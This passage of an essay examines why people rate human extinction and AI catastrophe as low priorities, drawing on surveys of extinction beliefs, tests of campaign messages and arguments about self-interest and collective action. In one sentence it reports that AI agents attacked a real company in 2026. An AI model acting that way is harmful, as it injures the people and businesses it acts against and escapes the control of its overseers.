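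Self-interest could also explain the original answers. The first catastrophe gives each person an 80% chance of dying, and the second raises that by only 20 percentage points. The study can't separate concern for oneself from concern for everyone now alive, because either would lead people to judge the first increase as worse. Either way, most people already care about the deaths of living people, while someone arguing on behalf of future generations first has to bring them to mind.

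### Eight billion deaths

The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued that people's concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, an effect he calls psychic numbing. People may feel strongly about one identified child but feel little difference between a disaster that kills a million people and one that kills a billion.

An experiment by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, fits this account. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's very highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million people. Extinction would kill 8,000 times as many people, so someone who counted every death equally and gave top priority to a 20% risk to the city should do the same for a 0.0025%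 risk of extinction.

The answers were much higher than that. The median was 20% for people who considered only extinction and 9.5% for those who considered the city first. Thinking about the city evidently made extinction seem worse, although some people may have felt that their second number had to be smaller than their first. But it had no detectable effect on how people divided limited resources between extinction risks and problems such as healthcare and homelessness. On a scale from −3 to +3, the two groups averaged 0.54 and 0.64.

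Training in expected value didn't help either. In another experiment, 568 Americans either took a 10–15 minute course, with exercises about an unlikely but deadly volcanic eruption, or took no course. The course didn't change their priorities, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12% to 5%, so more of them thought the danger fell below their own threshold.

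People can also set a high threshold with good reason, rather than from numbness, if they doubt that a programme would remove much of the risk. Coleman and colleagues note that people might think prevention is possible in principle but too difficult or too marginal to be worth a large investment.

### Concern is common, priority is rare

The public can seem either alarmed or indifferent about extinction, depending on the survey question. In one of the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. They would spend a median of 11% of global income on it, more than the average in Jones's simulations. But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car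 crashes.

Despite the low rank, the median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, which is about 0.05% a year and nearly five times the risk of dying on the roads. In the first survey, the median respondent thought extinction would deserve top priority at a probability of 30%. In a Chinese sample, the medians were 15% for the chance of extinction and 40% for the top-priority threshold. These questions covered extinction from any cause, and the researchers collected the answers between 2022 and 2024.

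Many people say they worry about AI but rank it below other problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that in various polls around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. It also describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), in which respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. These results can both be true, since people can say they are concerned about AI without comparing it with other problems, but a ranking requires that comparison. Both results predate 2026, when AI agents attacked a real company and employees of the leading developers spoke publicly about extinction, so AI may rank higher now.

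Some critics fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Participants saw five news items about existential risks, AI's benefits, or immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, while a control group saw none.

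Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. So the evidence is against the idea that existential risk generally distracts people from immediate harms, at least just after they have read a few headlines.

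People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They also rated the two kinds of harm as about equal in impact if they happened, even though existential harms include the end of humanity. Psychic numbing could explain the similar impact ratings, but so could the rating scale's upper limit of ten.

### What personal messages have achieved

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk less about extinction and more about harms people can imagine in their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that AI's risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They also found that few people searched the internet for "AI extinction" even after prominent warnings, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when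 newspapers reported the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

The researchers work for advocacy and communications organisations, so they had a practical reason to look for a persuasive message. Their results still make sense, because a parent can picture losing a child far more easily than she can picture a superintelligence taking over the world.

The test doesn't show that personal relevance was the reason. A warning about jobs is more personal than one about extinction, but it is also more familiar and easier to believe, and people can think of laws that might help. A cleaner experiment would describe the same catastrophe with the same probability to everyone, but tell one group that humanity has a 1% chance of dying out and another that they and their children have a 1% chance of being killed. None of the AI studies described here makes that comparison.

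The second version could even backfire. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of their own deaths become defensive and cling to their existing beliefs. If so, the figures at the start of this section might drive some readers away. Yet the researchers also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion. They say it succeeded because people at the time knew the images of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This implies that fear of death is not a great barrier when people can picture the danger.

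A campaign about jobs and children might also win support for the wrong policies. An age limit for chatbots could protect teenagers without slowing anyone trying to build superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues expect everyday worries to create political demand for broader measures too. That is plausible if new laws give regulators wider powers over AI companies, but a government could just as easily pass the narrow law and do nothing more.

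### Is distance the main obstacle?

Researchers have studied how people respond to climate change for longer than they have studied responses to AI risk. Schubert and colleagues cite studies that attribute inaction on climate change partly to psychological distance, the sense that a problem concerns other places, later times or other people. Experiments that try to make the threat feel closer, for instance by describing floods in the reader's own region instead of melting ice in the Arctic, have had mixed results and have often barely changed people's willingness to act. One possible reason is that a local example also makes the problem seem smaller.

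The evidence from climate change is therefore a reason to doubt that people would act on AI risk just because it felt closer. The comparison is imperfect, because many people have lived through extreme weather and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Distance might matter more for a danger without familiar examples.

Disbelief is a simpler explanation, but it can't be the whole explanation either. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study rated existential risks as less likely than other harms, and someone who thinks a catastrophe is practically impossible won't care how many people it would kill. But the median American in the extinction surveys gave a 5% chance and still ranked other problems higher.

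People may also feel personally helpless. In a survey of Americans by Coleman and colleagues, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. But when respondents rated how much different groups could do, on a scale from 1 to 7, typical citizens averaged only 3.0, compared with 4.9 for companies and 5.8 for governments.

This low opinion of what one citizen can do is roughly correct for a selfish person. The $1 trillion safety programme from the first section would cost each American about $2,900. If it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the protection is worth $10,000 to each of them at the standard value of a statistical life, so everyone gains if everyone pays. But if one woman gives $2,900 voluntarily, and her contribution reduces the risk proportionally, she lowers her own risk by about three in a trillion. That is worth three-thousandths of a cent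 to her and $10,000 to the country as a whole.

A seat belt protects the person who wears it, so fear of dying in a car crash is a reason to wear one. Fear of dying in an AI catastrophe gives a selfish person a reason to want the government to act, but almost no reason to act herself. Messages about personal danger are therefore more likely to change what people want from their government than to make them donate or volunteer. For that, campaigners probably have to appeal to concern for others, or show that many others are joining in.

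### Should personal stakes make a difference?

The strongest objection to all such appeals is that they contain no information about the odds. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.01% has no reason to raise her estimate when she learns that the catastrophe would affect her personally. She does learn how much she would lose if she were wrong, which is a good reason to examine the evidence more carefully. If the Missouri experiment is a guide, people who feel affected pay more attention to the quality of an argument, so they might examine the case for a high risk and reject it.

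People can consider a message carefully and still be biased. Psychologists generally expected people with something at stake to weigh messages without much bias, but according to the dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, experiments on this produced "somewhat unstable results". Its own two experiments gave some support to the idea that personal stakes lead to unbiased thinking only when people know little about the topic beforehand. People who already know a lot have more material for defending what they want to believe.

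People close to AI may judge its risks according to their own interests. An investor in an AI company gains if the public thinks the danger is small, and a programmer who expects to lose her job to AI may welcome any argument for stopping it. A safety researcher's career also depends on the problem being serious. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, men and richer people were more optimistic about AI, while women and people on lower incomes were more concerned. Their different prospects could explain some of this gap, but we can't infer from it which group is right. Each group has reason to check the arguments that suit it for flaws.

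Self-interest does not always favour caution. Bostrom's model implies that an 80-year-old American man, who has a 62% chance of dying within ten years anyway, may want superintelligence sooner than his 40-year-old daughter does. If either of them also cares about the other, or about people they will never meet, a calculation based only on their own years of life will give the wrong answer.
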